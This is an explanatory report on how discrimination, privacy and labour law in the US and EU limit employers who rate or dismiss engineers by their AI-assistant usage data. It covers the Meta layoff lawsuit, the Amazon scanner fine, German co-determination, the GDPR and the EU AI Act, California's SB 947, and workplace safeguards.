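### The four-fifths rule

Since 1978, federal agencies have used a rule of thumb for adverse impact. They divide one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and generally treat a result below four fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. In a layoff, the selection rate is the share of employees who keep their jobs. If a company keeps 92% of its men and 70% of its women, the ratio is 70 ÷ 92, or 0.76, which is below 0.8.

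The ratio does not show whether the gap could be due to chance. If the company had 25 men and 10 women, it kept 23 men and 7 women. If it had chosen the five people it let go at random, it would have picked at least three women about one time in eight. With 250 men and 100 women, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 draws.

A low ratio also does not show what caused the gap. Most of the women may have worked on a product that the company closed, for example. To find out whether a usage score was responsible, an analyst would have to rerun the selection without the score and see who would have kept their jobs. Even if the score did cause the gap, the employer could still try to justify it.

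A ratio above 0.8 proves even less, particularly in layoffs. In the example of the 1,000 engineers, the company kept 74% of those who had taken leave and 91% of the rest. Agencies apply the rule to race, sex and ethnic group rather than to leave, but the same arithmetic gives 0.81. That would pass, although engineers who had taken leave were almost three times as likely to lose their jobs. A company that dismisses 2% of its men and 8% of its women has a ratio of 0.94. When most people keep their jobs, comparing each group's rate of job loss is more informative.

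### California's rules on automated decisions

California has gone further than the federal government, with new regulations under its Fair Employment and Housing Act that took effect on October 1, 2025. According to the law firm Carlton Fields (2026), they forbid automated-decision systems that produce disparate impact on the basis of disability or sex. The act also covers race and age, among other characteristics.

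The definition of an automated-decision system covers a computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. A tool that ranks engineers by AI use for a calibration meeting could well qualify, even though managers decide every rating, but an ordinary spreadsheet of token bills generally would not. Employers must keep the data from such systems for four years, which could matter a great deal to a worker who learns about a score only after losing a job.

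The regulations don't oblige employers to test for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer tested, how well and how recently it did so, and what it did about the results. An employer that has never compared the scores of men and women, or of people who took leave and people who didn't, will have a weaker defence.

California's privacy agency completed a separate set of rules in 2025 for automated decisions about matters such as pay, promotion and dismissal. Employers have until January 1, 2027 to comply, and their duties include notifying workers. The rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. An employer could therefore avoid them by showing that a manager really weighed the case, but that wouldn't end a discrimination claim.

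### The complaint against Meta

The first prominent American lawsuit over AI-use scores and layoffs is against Meta. In April 2026 the company announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and on May 20 it notified the workers it had chosen. Twenty-six of them sued on July 13 in federal court in northern California, under the names Doe 1 to Doe 26. They include engineers, managers, researchers and designers, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026).

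The plaintiffs allege that a "constellation" of AI systems drew up the list of people to dismiss, in place of managers who knew the work. Finet, in *Meta Faces First AI‑Driven Layoff Lawsuit Over Medical and Family Leave Bias*, lists the systems they name:

- Metamate, an internal assistant based on a large language model;
- "second brain" agents that use an employee's messages and documents to reproduce their work;
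- productivity scores calculated from keystrokes, screen content, mouse activity, browser history, messages and email on company devices;
- dashboards of each employee's token use;
- AI-assisted review tools, including Checkpoint.

Usage data make up only part of the case. If the allegations are true, a person on leave would have logged fewer keystrokes and messages as well as fewer tokens.

The plaintiffs also allege that AI adoption was Checkpoint's main metric and that many employees' scores dropped sharply after a holiday or protected leave. Meta's dashboards sorted employees into "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled", according to passages of the complaint quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). Meta later denied using such labels in reviews.

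Every plaintiff had taken, requested or received approval for protected leave in the previous 24 months. They include eight women who took maternity or pregnancy leave, four men who took parental leave and one woman who cared for a relative, according to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). One man with a serious health condition alleges that a manager warned him he would be on the layoff list if he took medical leave. This allegation would support his case even if no software had played a part, and it describes the kind of human bias that employers say neutral figures would prevent.

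The number of plaintiffs isn't enough to show that Meta disproportionately laid off people who had taken leave. If 5% of its staff had taken protected leave in the previous two years, a layoff of 8,000 people that ignored leave would have included about 400 of them. Showing a disproportion would require comparing the layoff rates of people who took leave and people who didn't, and only Meta has those figures.

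The 71-page complaint contains 21 legal claims under federal statutes on leave, disability, sex and pregnancy and the laws of several states. The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also accuse Meta of failing to test its systems for bias, in breach of rules in California and New York City. This looks like one of the weaker claims, because in California a lack of testing is evidence and not an offence in itself, and New York City's audit requirement covers hiring and promotion, not layoffs.

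### Meta's denial

Meta says that people, not AI, made the layoff decisions. Its main evidence is a sworn declaration by Linh Doan, a director in its personnel department. Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* that, according to Doan, business leaders chose whom to lay off by job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialized skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. Doan also said that Meta picked none of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability. Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* that Meta has separately denied basing layoffs or performance reviews on AI usage.

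Doan's list includes one way usage data could have indirectly affected layoffs without software choosing anyone. Low AI use could have reduced someone's performance rating, and a manager could then have relied on that rating. Whether this could have happened depends partly on which ratings Meta used. Meta had promised to leave usage figures out of the 2025 reviews, but later ratings from Checkpoint might include them. Meta's broader denial, if accurate, rules out this route too.

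### The judge's order of July 17

The plaintiffs had signed agreements to settle disputes with Meta through arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. The agreements still allow a court to order temporary relief, so the plaintiffs asked Judge William Orrick to stop Meta from completing their dismissals, which were due to begin on July 22, while arbitrators decided whether Meta had discriminated.

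Judges weigh four things before granting an emergency order: whether the plaintiffs are likely to win, whether they would suffer harm that nobody could repair later, which side would suffer more, and whether the order would serve the public interest. Federal courts in the western states will accept "serious questions" about the merits in place of likely success, but only if the balance of hardship tips sharply towards the plaintiffs.

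Orrick found that the plaintiffs had raised serious questions, but not that they were likely to succeed. They had no direct evidence that AI had played a part in the choice, since "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner reports that Orrick felt bound to accept Meta's account because the plaintiffs had nothing to rebut it. But he did not find that account to be true. Black (2026) quotes him in *Wave of the Future* as writing that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, would be needed "to test the credibility of Meta's declarants". The plaintiffs' lawyers said the order confirmed that "the core of this case is moving forward". That is a generous reading, since "serious questions" is the lower of the two standards.

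Orrick denied the request mainly because he didn't consider most of the harm irreparable. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, the plaintiffs said that they would lose health insurance, leave, unvested shares and immigration status, and that the layoffs could not be undone once final. Their lawyer Barbara Cowan told Orrick that there was "no do-over for bonding with a new baby". Meta's lawyer replied that the plaintiffs would lose only the company's subsidy for their insurance, not the insurance itself. Orrick concluded that an arbitrator could remedy every harm except the loss of immigration status with damages, back pay or similar relief.

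Orrick treated immigration differently because four of the plaintiffs held work visas that Meta sponsored. After losing their jobs, they would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He wrote that this "likely" amounted to irreparable harm, and he ordered Meta to explain by July 23 how and why it had selected the four. He also said he might reconsider if the plaintiffs found evidence of how Meta had used AI.

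### The August hearing and arbitration

The plaintiffs next sought a preliminary injunction, which would have preserved their jobs and benefits until the arbitrations ended. According to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026), Meta argued on August 10 that an injunction would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent" and that an arbitrator could grant the plaintiffs everything they wanted.

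At the hearing on August 24, Orrick indicated that he would probably refuse. Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that the evidence so far had not persuaded Orrick that the plaintiffs were likely to win. Orrick thought the claims were better suited to arbitration, where he said the plaintiffs could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs.

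The audit is the plaintiffs' most useful request. Under their proposal, an outsider would examine the inputs and weights behind the selection, check whether they included leave or any proxy for it, and recalculate the scores without its effect. The corrected scores would show which plaintiffs, if any, Meta could not justify selecting. The audit could also clear Meta if the auditor found that usage scores had played no part.

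The public may never learn the result, because arbitration is confidential and each plaintiff has to bring a separate case. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers not involved in the dispute, told Wiessner that someone who proved a system discriminatory "left and right" could not share the proof with other employees. Brian Markovitz, another employment lawyer, expects the arbitrations to end in confidential agreements that set little precedent. Companies say arbitration is faster and cheaper than going to court.

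A related case against Workday, which sells personnel software, does not face this obstacle because the plaintiffs are job applicants who never signed an arbitration agreement with the company. They allege that its screening tools filtered them out because of race, age or disability, which Workday denies. On June 22, 2026, a federal judge allowed their claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Job applicants may therefore obtain a public ruling on how disparate-impact law applies to an automated score before employees do.

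## Legal limits on collecting usage data and scoring workers

Whether an employer may judge engineers by usage data depends on where they work. In most of the United States, an employer that doesn't discriminate or penalize protected leave faces few other limits. In the European Union, an employer has to justify both collecting the data and using them to judge people, and in some countries it must first reach an agreement with workers' representatives. A company with engineers in Seattle and Munich may therefore be free to rank its Seattle engineers by token use but not its Munich engineers.

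### Collecting data for one purpose and using them for another

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. A Copilot report that lists engineers' logins is therefore personal data, even if the only other information in it is usage counts. An employer needs a legal basis for collecting this data, and consent seldom works because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Most employers instead rely on their "legitimate interests", which means showing that they need the data for a genuine purpose and that employees' rights don't outweigh that purpose. Collecting data to pay the bill, withdraw idle licences or investigate security incidents usually meets this test.

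The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation restricts the use of the same records to judge engineers. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and may not later use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The GDPR lists five factors for deciding what is compatible. The table applies them to an employer that collected token records for billing and now wants to use those records to rate engineers.

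| Factor | Billing records used for ratings |
|---|---|
| Link between the two purposes | Weak, since a bill shows cost and a rating judges work |
| Relationship between the parties | Unequal, and engineers often can't refuse the tool |
| Nature of the data | Mostly harmless, though a gap of several weeks can reveal an illness or a birth |
| Consequences for the person | Lower pay, a missed promotion or dismissal |
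| Safeguards | Strong if the employer uses only team totals, weak if it keeps the names |

Most of these factors weigh against the employer. It can avoid the comparison by naming performance evaluation as a purpose from the start and telling staff, but it then has to justify the evaluation itself.

The principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. The weak evidence that usage predicts output is therefore a legal problem as well as a practical one. An employer that cares about commits can count them directly, and it would struggle to explain why it also needs each person's token total to judge their work. An employer that considers skill with AI part of the job would still need evidence that tokens measure that skill.

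### Amazon's warehouse scanners

A French case about warehouse scanners shows how these principles apply to individual productivity figures. Amazon France Logistique calculated these figures from the scans workers made with handheld devices. The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, inspected the company in November 2019 and fined it €32 million in December 2023. It objected to the tracking of inactivity and scanning speed and thought Amazon kept far too much data, according to Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024).

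Amazon appealed, and on December 23, 2025, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million and overturned the CNIL's findings on three indicators, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*.

| Practice | What Amazon recorded | CNIL, 2023 | Council of State, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart while storing items | Unlawful | Lawful |
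| Idle time | A scanner inactive for more than ten minutes during certain tasks | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Latency time | Scanner activity just before and after breaks | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Retention | Every quality and productivity indicator, for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The Council of State accepted the first indicator because Amazon used it to find storage errors rather than to set a pace, and the second because that indicator ignored short pauses. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the association of the EU's supreme administrative courts, summarises the court's reasoning that the indicators went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not interfere excessively with workers' privacy, health or safety.

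Amazon lost on data retention because it couldn't explain why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days. It had said that it used the data to reassign, advise and evaluate workers and to plan their work. Under the GDPR, the employer has to prove that it needs the data. The Council of State called the breach "serious negligence".

The ruling is better for employers than the original fine, since it confirms that a European employer may collect productivity figures about named workers. But the three indicators the court accepted were triggered only in narrow circumstances, whereas a coding assistant records every prompt and edit. An alert like Shopify's, which reports an engineer only when spending jumps, is closer to those indicators.

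Retention would be the harder issue in a performance review. An employer that reviews engineers every six months would want about 26 weeks of figures, almost six times as long as Amazon kept its data. The ruling sets no general 31-day limit, so the employer could still try to justify keeping data that long, but it would have to do so for each column in the report. The CNIL had suggested that Amazon could use selected figures, totaled by week. An employer could similarly keep a quarterly total and delete the daily rows.

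The Council of State also declined to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, so courts in other countries may set different limits. Amazon didn't contest several other breaches, including its failure to inform temporary workers properly about its privacy policy. A software firm that gives contractors Copilot accounts also has to tell them how it uses their data.

### The works council's say in Germany

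In Germany, an employer usually can't introduce this kind of monitoring on its own if its staff have elected a works council. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "intended" broadly, so a device qualifies if it is objectively suited to collecting and recording such information, whatever the employer plans to do with it. The court repeated this in a 2022 decision on Microsoft's Office 365. Cornelißen concludes that a dashboard that attributes AI use to individuals fairly obviously qualifies.

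An employer can't necessarily avoid the rule by reporting only team totals. The Federal Labour Court has applied it to data about small groups when pressure on the group is likely to reach each member. A manager told that a team of five has low AI use would probably press its members to use it more.

Co-determination gives the council more power than consultation does. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. An employer may therefore be allowed to use the tool only under conditions, such as a ban on using individual figures in reviews. The council can go to court to stop an employer that proceeds without an agreement. Cornelißen doubts that any council would agree to a ranking like Meta's.

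Two other sections of the Act apply even if a manager calculates the scores by hand. One requires the works council to approve general principles for assessing staff, and the other requires it to approve guidelines for choosing people for transfer or dismissal. A rubric that rated AI use as a skill would probably need approval under the first, and a layoff formula that included that rating would need approval under the second.

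### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

In the first German ruling on co-determination over ChatGPT, on January 16, 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court refused a works council's request for a temporary injunction against a global medical technology manufacturer. The company had published guidelines and a manual that encouraged staff to use ChatGPT for work. Employees could use it voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The works council wanted the company to stop the use of ChatGPT and take the guidelines off the intranet.

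The Hamburg Labour Court found no monitoring by the employer because staff used ChatGPT in a browser and the employer couldn't see the data OpenAI collected about them. Bird & Bird's *Erstes Urteil zu Rechten des Betriebsrats bei Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* stresses that use was voluntary and the accounts were private. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) emphasizes that the employer supplied no AI infrastructure. A browser can record which sites someone visits, but the works council had already agreed to the use of browsers.

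Company-run Copilot accounts differ on almost every point that helped the Hamburg employer.

| | ChatGPT in the Hamburg case | Copilot on company accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The employee's own | Assigned by the employer |
| Payment | By the employee | By the employer |
| Use | Voluntary | Voluntary or required |
| Who holds the usage records | The tool's maker | GitHub and the employer's administrators |
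| What the employer can see about one person | Nothing from the tool | Last use, requests, acceptances, lines and credits |

Even if an employer leaves Copilot's usage metrics switched off, the licence report still shows when each named person last used the tool, which is information about behaviour. Under the Federal Labour Court's test, the employer's promise not to look at this information wouldn't matter. The Hamburg ruling, a first-instance decision in an urgent case, therefore gives little support to an employer that supplies the assistant itself.

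A firm could copy the Hamburg arrangement and let engineers use private accounts, but it would lose the security logs and central settings that it bought company accounts to get. Most software firms would find that a lot to give up to avoid a negotiation.

A works council's approval also doesn't by itself make data processing lawful under the GDPR. One German employer's works agreement allowed it to transfer certain employee data to its American parent to test Workday, a personnel system. The employer transferred more than the agreement covered, and an employee sued. In December 2024 the Court of Justice held that such agreements must respect the GDPR's general principles and that judges may review them fully. The Federal Labour Court later awarded the employee €200 for the loss of control over the data, an amount that few engineers would sue for alone.

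Other countries give workers' representatives less power. French employers must consult their works council before introducing new technology, but they don't need its approval. Courts can enforce this requirement. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's pilot of AI tools until the council had finished giving its opinion.

### When a manager's signature is enough

An employer that holds the data lawfully is still limited in how it makes decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a specific law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

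The article covers any automated processing, including a spreadsheet formula. It would probably apply if a European company's software deducted 200 yuan from everyone who repeatedly missed a query target, without human review. Its application is less clear in the usual case, where a manager signs a rating after seeing a score. European regulators' guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

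The Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA revealed only the general method, arguing that lenders made the decisions. On December 7, 2023, the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA wouldn't count as the decision-maker and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

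An analytics vendor that turned telemetry into an "AI fluency" score would be in a similar position to SCHUFA if managers nearly always followed the score. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA's score predicted behaviour, while a token total only records it, and because the ruling concerned a score passed between two companies. But the court's worry about a gap in protection applies just as well when a personnel department calculates scores that managers can't explain.

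The court didn't define how strong the reliance has to be. In the case before it, a low score led to refusal almost every time. An engineer could check a company's ratings for a similar pattern. At JetBrains, the heavier token user made fewer commits in about 35% of pairs of users, so managers who also looked at the work would often rank the lighter user higher. Ratings that matched the token ranking almost perfectly would suggest that managers had considered little else.

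Two groups of cases in Amsterdam examined what human reviewers did. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. It said that employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges disagreed because Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had the knowledge and authority to make a real difference, and the drivers hadn't had a chance to speak to them. The judges described the human involvement as little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the decisions.

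In Ola's case, the judges found that several systems made automated decisions about drivers, including one that gave each driver a fraud probability score. Ola therefore had to tell drivers more about how these systems worked. Both rulings gave drivers information they could use to dispute a decision, but neither banned companies from scoring drivers.

A calibration meeting would probably appear to involve more human judgment than Uber's review, because several managers who know at least some of the engineers discuss the ratings. But a meeting that settled 60 ratings in two hours would average two minutes on each, and a manager who didn't know an engineer might have little information beyond the dashboard. If a European engineer challenged a rating, the employer would need records of what the managers considered. The judge in the lawsuit over Meta's layoffs provisionally accepted Meta's statement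 that people had chosen whom to dismiss. A court applying Article 22 would also have to consider how much those people had relied on scores.

Ride-hailing drivers and other platform workers now have more specific protection. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to implement a directive that requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end a platform worker's contract. Engineers in ordinary jobs still depend on Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening that article so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

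### Scores that nobody can check

Even a careful manager can't correct a score without knowing how the software produced it. Teachers in Houston, Texas, faced this problem when their school district rated them partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each had raised pupils' test results. The district used the score to decide whom to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its formula and code secret, even from the district.

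In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to take their claim to trial. The US Constitution bars government employers from taking away a protected job without due process, and the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores for errors in the data or the code. The district had also admitted that it couldn't quickly correct one teacher's score, because a correction would change other teachers' scores. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't independently verify.

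The ruling doesn't protect engineers at private companies, because constitutional due process applies only to government employers, but they face the same practical problem. A raw token count is easy to explain, but a platform that combines 200 data points, as Meta's Checkpoint reportedly could, may be almost as opaque to an engineer as the SAS formula was to a teacher. Rankings also have the problem Houston admitted, that correcting one person's result can change other people's. If an employer corrects the total of someone who was on leave, everyone that person overtakes moves down a place.

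European workers have a stronger claim to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The company had to explain, in a form the customer could understand, which data it had used and how they affected the result, and a complex formula wouldn't be enough. A company that invokes trade secrets has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An engineer in Europe could use the same right to ask for an explanation of an automated score that affected their pay.

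### How the EU AI Act treats software that evaluates workers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and classes many of those used to manage workers as "high-risk". DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* lists tools that assess performance, determine pay, support promotion decisions, monitor behaviour or affect termination. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that under the draft guidelines, unlike under Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't matter for classification whether a human makes the final decision, although human involvement is one of the requirements for using a high-risk system.

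A simple token dashboard probably falls outside the Act, even though it measures the use of AI, because an AI system has to infer how to produce its output and the dashboard only adds up tokens. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) make a similar distinction for recruitment. They class tools that score or rank applicants as high-risk, while software that only displays an applicant's employment history may fall outside that class.

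A company's use of coding records becomes high-risk under the EU AI Act when it has AI judge the workers who produced them. Asking a language model to grade engineers' skill from their coding transcripts, much as a METR researcher had a model estimate how much time METR's staff saved, would be an evaluation of workers' performance. The draft guidelines name monitoring and worker evaluation among the managerial functions covered. The company might also take on the legal duties of the tool's maker, or "provider", if it changes the purpose of a tool that wasn't high-risk before. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original maker doesn't have to hand over its technical documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its tool into a high-risk system. The company could then be responsible for documenting a system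 that it doesn't fully understand.

An employer that only uses a high-risk system made by someone else has fewer duties:

- follow the maker's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as the GDPR, provides otherwise;
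- tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system at work;
- tell people when it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

The duty on input data matters most for usage figures. An employer that fed token totals into a performance model would have to show that they were relevant to performance, and none of the evidence so far shows this very convincingly. If the employer didn't correct for leave, the data would also be unrepresentative. The notice requirement is easier to meet, because the employer has to tell workers that the system exists but they can't veto it.

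These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the class of AI systems that includes those used in employment. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this the most consequential change in the package and warns companies not to treat it as a reason to delay.

The amended Act's high-risk rules also apply to systems that a company put into service before December 2, 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could introduce a scoring tool in November 2027 and stay outside the rules until it significantly redesigned the tool. Software firms revise their internal tools often, so few would stay outside for long, but the Act leaves room for argument about which changes are significant. Government employers, however, have to bring their older systems into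 compliance by August 2030.

The same amendments weaken one argument an employer might make for individual scores, that it needs to measure each engineer's use to comply with its duty to support AI literacy among staff. Under the revised article, companies that use AI don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual, so they can comply by providing training.

### Few limits in the United States

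The United States has no general federal data protection law like the GDPR. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages, but an employer that owns the accounts and has its workers' consent to monitoring usually falls within the law's exceptions. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell workers if they electronically monitor their email or internet use. New York's fines start at $500 and rise to $3,000 for repeated violations. A notice signed on the first day of work can be enough, and after that these state laws don't limit what the employer does with the records.

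California's privacy act comes closest to the European principles. Since 2023 it has fully covered employees of larger businesses, who can ask to see the data their employer holds on them. The employer's use of the data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose it was collected for, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. An employer whose notice mentioned only billing and security could therefore have trouble justifying using the data to rank workers, though it could fix much of that problem by rewriting the notice.

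Federal labour law offers narrower protection. In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, urged the board to treat intrusive monitoring and algorithmic management as presumptively unlawful if they would discourage a reasonable employee from organising with colleagues. Her acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew that memo in February 2025, before the board had adopted the idea. Employers are still barred from spying on workers' efforts to organise. Ranking engineers by the number of tokens they use would generally not break this law, but searching their prompts to find out who is drafting a petition about pay would carry a serious legal risk.

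Congress did not pass the Stop Spying Bosses Act or the No Robot Bosses Act, both introduced in 2023. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal, and has barred uses of AI that result in discrimination. Legislators in New York and Massachusetts have introduced bills that would restrict electronic monitoring more directly.

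In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline and termination. He objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" and "overly broad restrictions", HR Dive reported. State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, returned with a narrower one, SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from McNerney's office, described it as the first such law in the country.

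Unions sponsored SB 947 and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Newsom signed three related laws the same day. One requires mass-layoff notices to include information about AI, but only when AI or automation replaces the jobs, so using AI-adoption scores to choose whom to lay off wouldn't by itself trigger the requirement. The other two restrict surveillance in workplace bathrooms and AI that infers workers' emotions.

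Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that Annette Bernhardt, who studies workplace technology at the University of California, Berkeley, called the new laws a breakthrough and said there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. The second remark is too strong, given the notice laws and California's rules on discrimination by automated systems, but it fairly describes how little restricts the scoring itself.

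### What California's new law covers

Under SB 947, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker (full text in GovBuddy, 2026). If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer must notify the worker in writing, and the worker can request a description of the data the system used about them. The employer can't use the system's output for the decision if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

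The law has three important gaps for an engineer with a low usage score. First, it doesn't cover pay, promotion or performance ratings, where usage figures are most likely to count. Second, it excludes databases and datasets from its definition of a system, so a table of token totals probably doesn't qualify, although a score calculated from the table could. Third, the reviewer may corroborate a result with the same data that produced it. A manager could simply check that an engineer's low score matches a low token count, which would verify the calculation but show nothing about the engineer's work. The law allows the reviewer to use managers' evaluations, colleagues' reviews and the engineer's actual work, but doesn't require it.

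The ban on incomplete or misleading output could help more. An engineer who had spent 12 weeks on leave could argue that a usage total that wasn't adjusted for the leave was both incomplete and misleading. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

The penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large company. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that remedies such as reinstatement are also available. According to GovBuddy's summary, workers can sue too, but the law's enforcement provisions name only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement that includes its own protection from algorithmic management.

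An employer could also weaken the law's effect by separating the score from the dismissal. For example, low AI use might pull down an engineer's rating in January, and a director might then use past ratings to choose people for a layoff in May. The engineer would first have to show that the employer had used an automated system to make the dismissal decision. Even then, the employer could try to prove that it hadn't relied primarily on the system by pointing to the January rating, which a manager also signed.

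## Safeguards and what each one fixes

In most of the United States, engineers depend less on the law than on rules their employer adopts or their union negotiates. Such rules are now in dispute at The New York Times, whose Tech Guild represents around 700 software engineers, designers, analysts and product staff. *The AI fight brewing inside The New York Times* (Sato, 2026) reports that the company introduced software from DX, an engineering analytics firm, to improve developers' experience and measure the company as a whole. Ben Harnett, an engineer who chairs the union's committee on generative AI, says managers later applied its benchmarks to individuals. He says people were told in disciplinary meetings that they had made one pull request a week and were 25% below the industry standard. The Times disputes the union's description and did not answer Sato's specific questions about DX.

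If the union is right, the Times used data for a new purpose, did not tell the union, and compared people with different jobs. Each of these failures needs a different safeguard.

### Excluding usage data from reviews

The most direct safeguard is to bar managers from using coding assistant figures to decide ratings, pay, promotions or layoffs. This removes the incentive to pad the figures and keeps bonuses from depending on a weak predictor of output. Duolingo, the language-learning company, has taken roughly this step. In 2025 it made AI use a separate performance metric, and employees complained that this promoted AI for its own sake. Chief executive Luis von Ahn has since said that where AI can't help with a job, "we're not going to force you", SHRM reports.

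The main argument for the rule against using token counts in ratings is that they are a weak measure. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026) describes a survey in which 58% of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact by token use, and 57% called this ineffective for gauging real value. Neither figure shows how much fairer ratings become once a company drops the data.

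The rule has to cover figures that are partly based on usage. Otherwise a rubric that rewards "AI fluency", or a vendor's combined score, can reintroduce token counts. The company also still needs a way to rate people. Ankit Jain, who earlier suggested to LeadDev that companies combine tokens with lines of code, now recommends measures of quality, such as how often AI-assisted changes cause faults and how much review each change needs. He wants companies to apply these to whole systems rather than individuals. They would help a company evaluate its tools, but managers would still have to judge each engineer's work themselves.

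### Keeping billing and security data away from personnel decisions

Jain thinks companies went wrong by "letting an onboarding metric be used for performance-management". A company can make such use harder by limiting who can open records that name individual employees. For example, the access rules in GitHub's *Team-level Copilot usage metrics now available via API* (2026) let a company allow someone in finance to fetch Copilot figures without giving managers or HR staff access.

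Some analytics products offer a similar choice. According to Software.com's guide *GitHub Copilot Metrics*, customers get figures on individual developers only if they connect the product with an enterprise access token. Customers who use only Software.com's GitHub app get figures for teams with at least five active licences on a given day, so they never load developers' names into the dashboard their managers use.

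Separation is hardest at small companies, where the person who administers the tools may also decide the ratings. It also needs an exception for cases such as a security investigation finding that an engineer sent customers' data to a private account. Personnel staff have to know about that finding, but they can receive it without access to everyone's records. Vendors' documentation shows that this separation is technically possible, though there is little evidence on how well companies maintain it.

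### Reporting on teams only

GitHub sells records that name individual users, but it recommends "measuring at the organization or team level" at all stages, ideally with groups whose members commit code to the same service or application. DORA calls company-wide totals meaningless and suggests measuring token use by team, application or use case. Group figures are usually enough for choosing tools and planning training.

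A team total can still reveal one person's figure. Suppose a company publishes two reports for the same month.

| Report | People | Acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| The whole team | 6 | 312 |
| The same team without one member | 5 | 262 |
| Difference | 1 | 50 |

Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth person accepted 50 suggestions. A company can easily produce two such reports, for instance by grouping the same people once by product and once by project. GitHub counts an engineer who belongs to several teams in each one.

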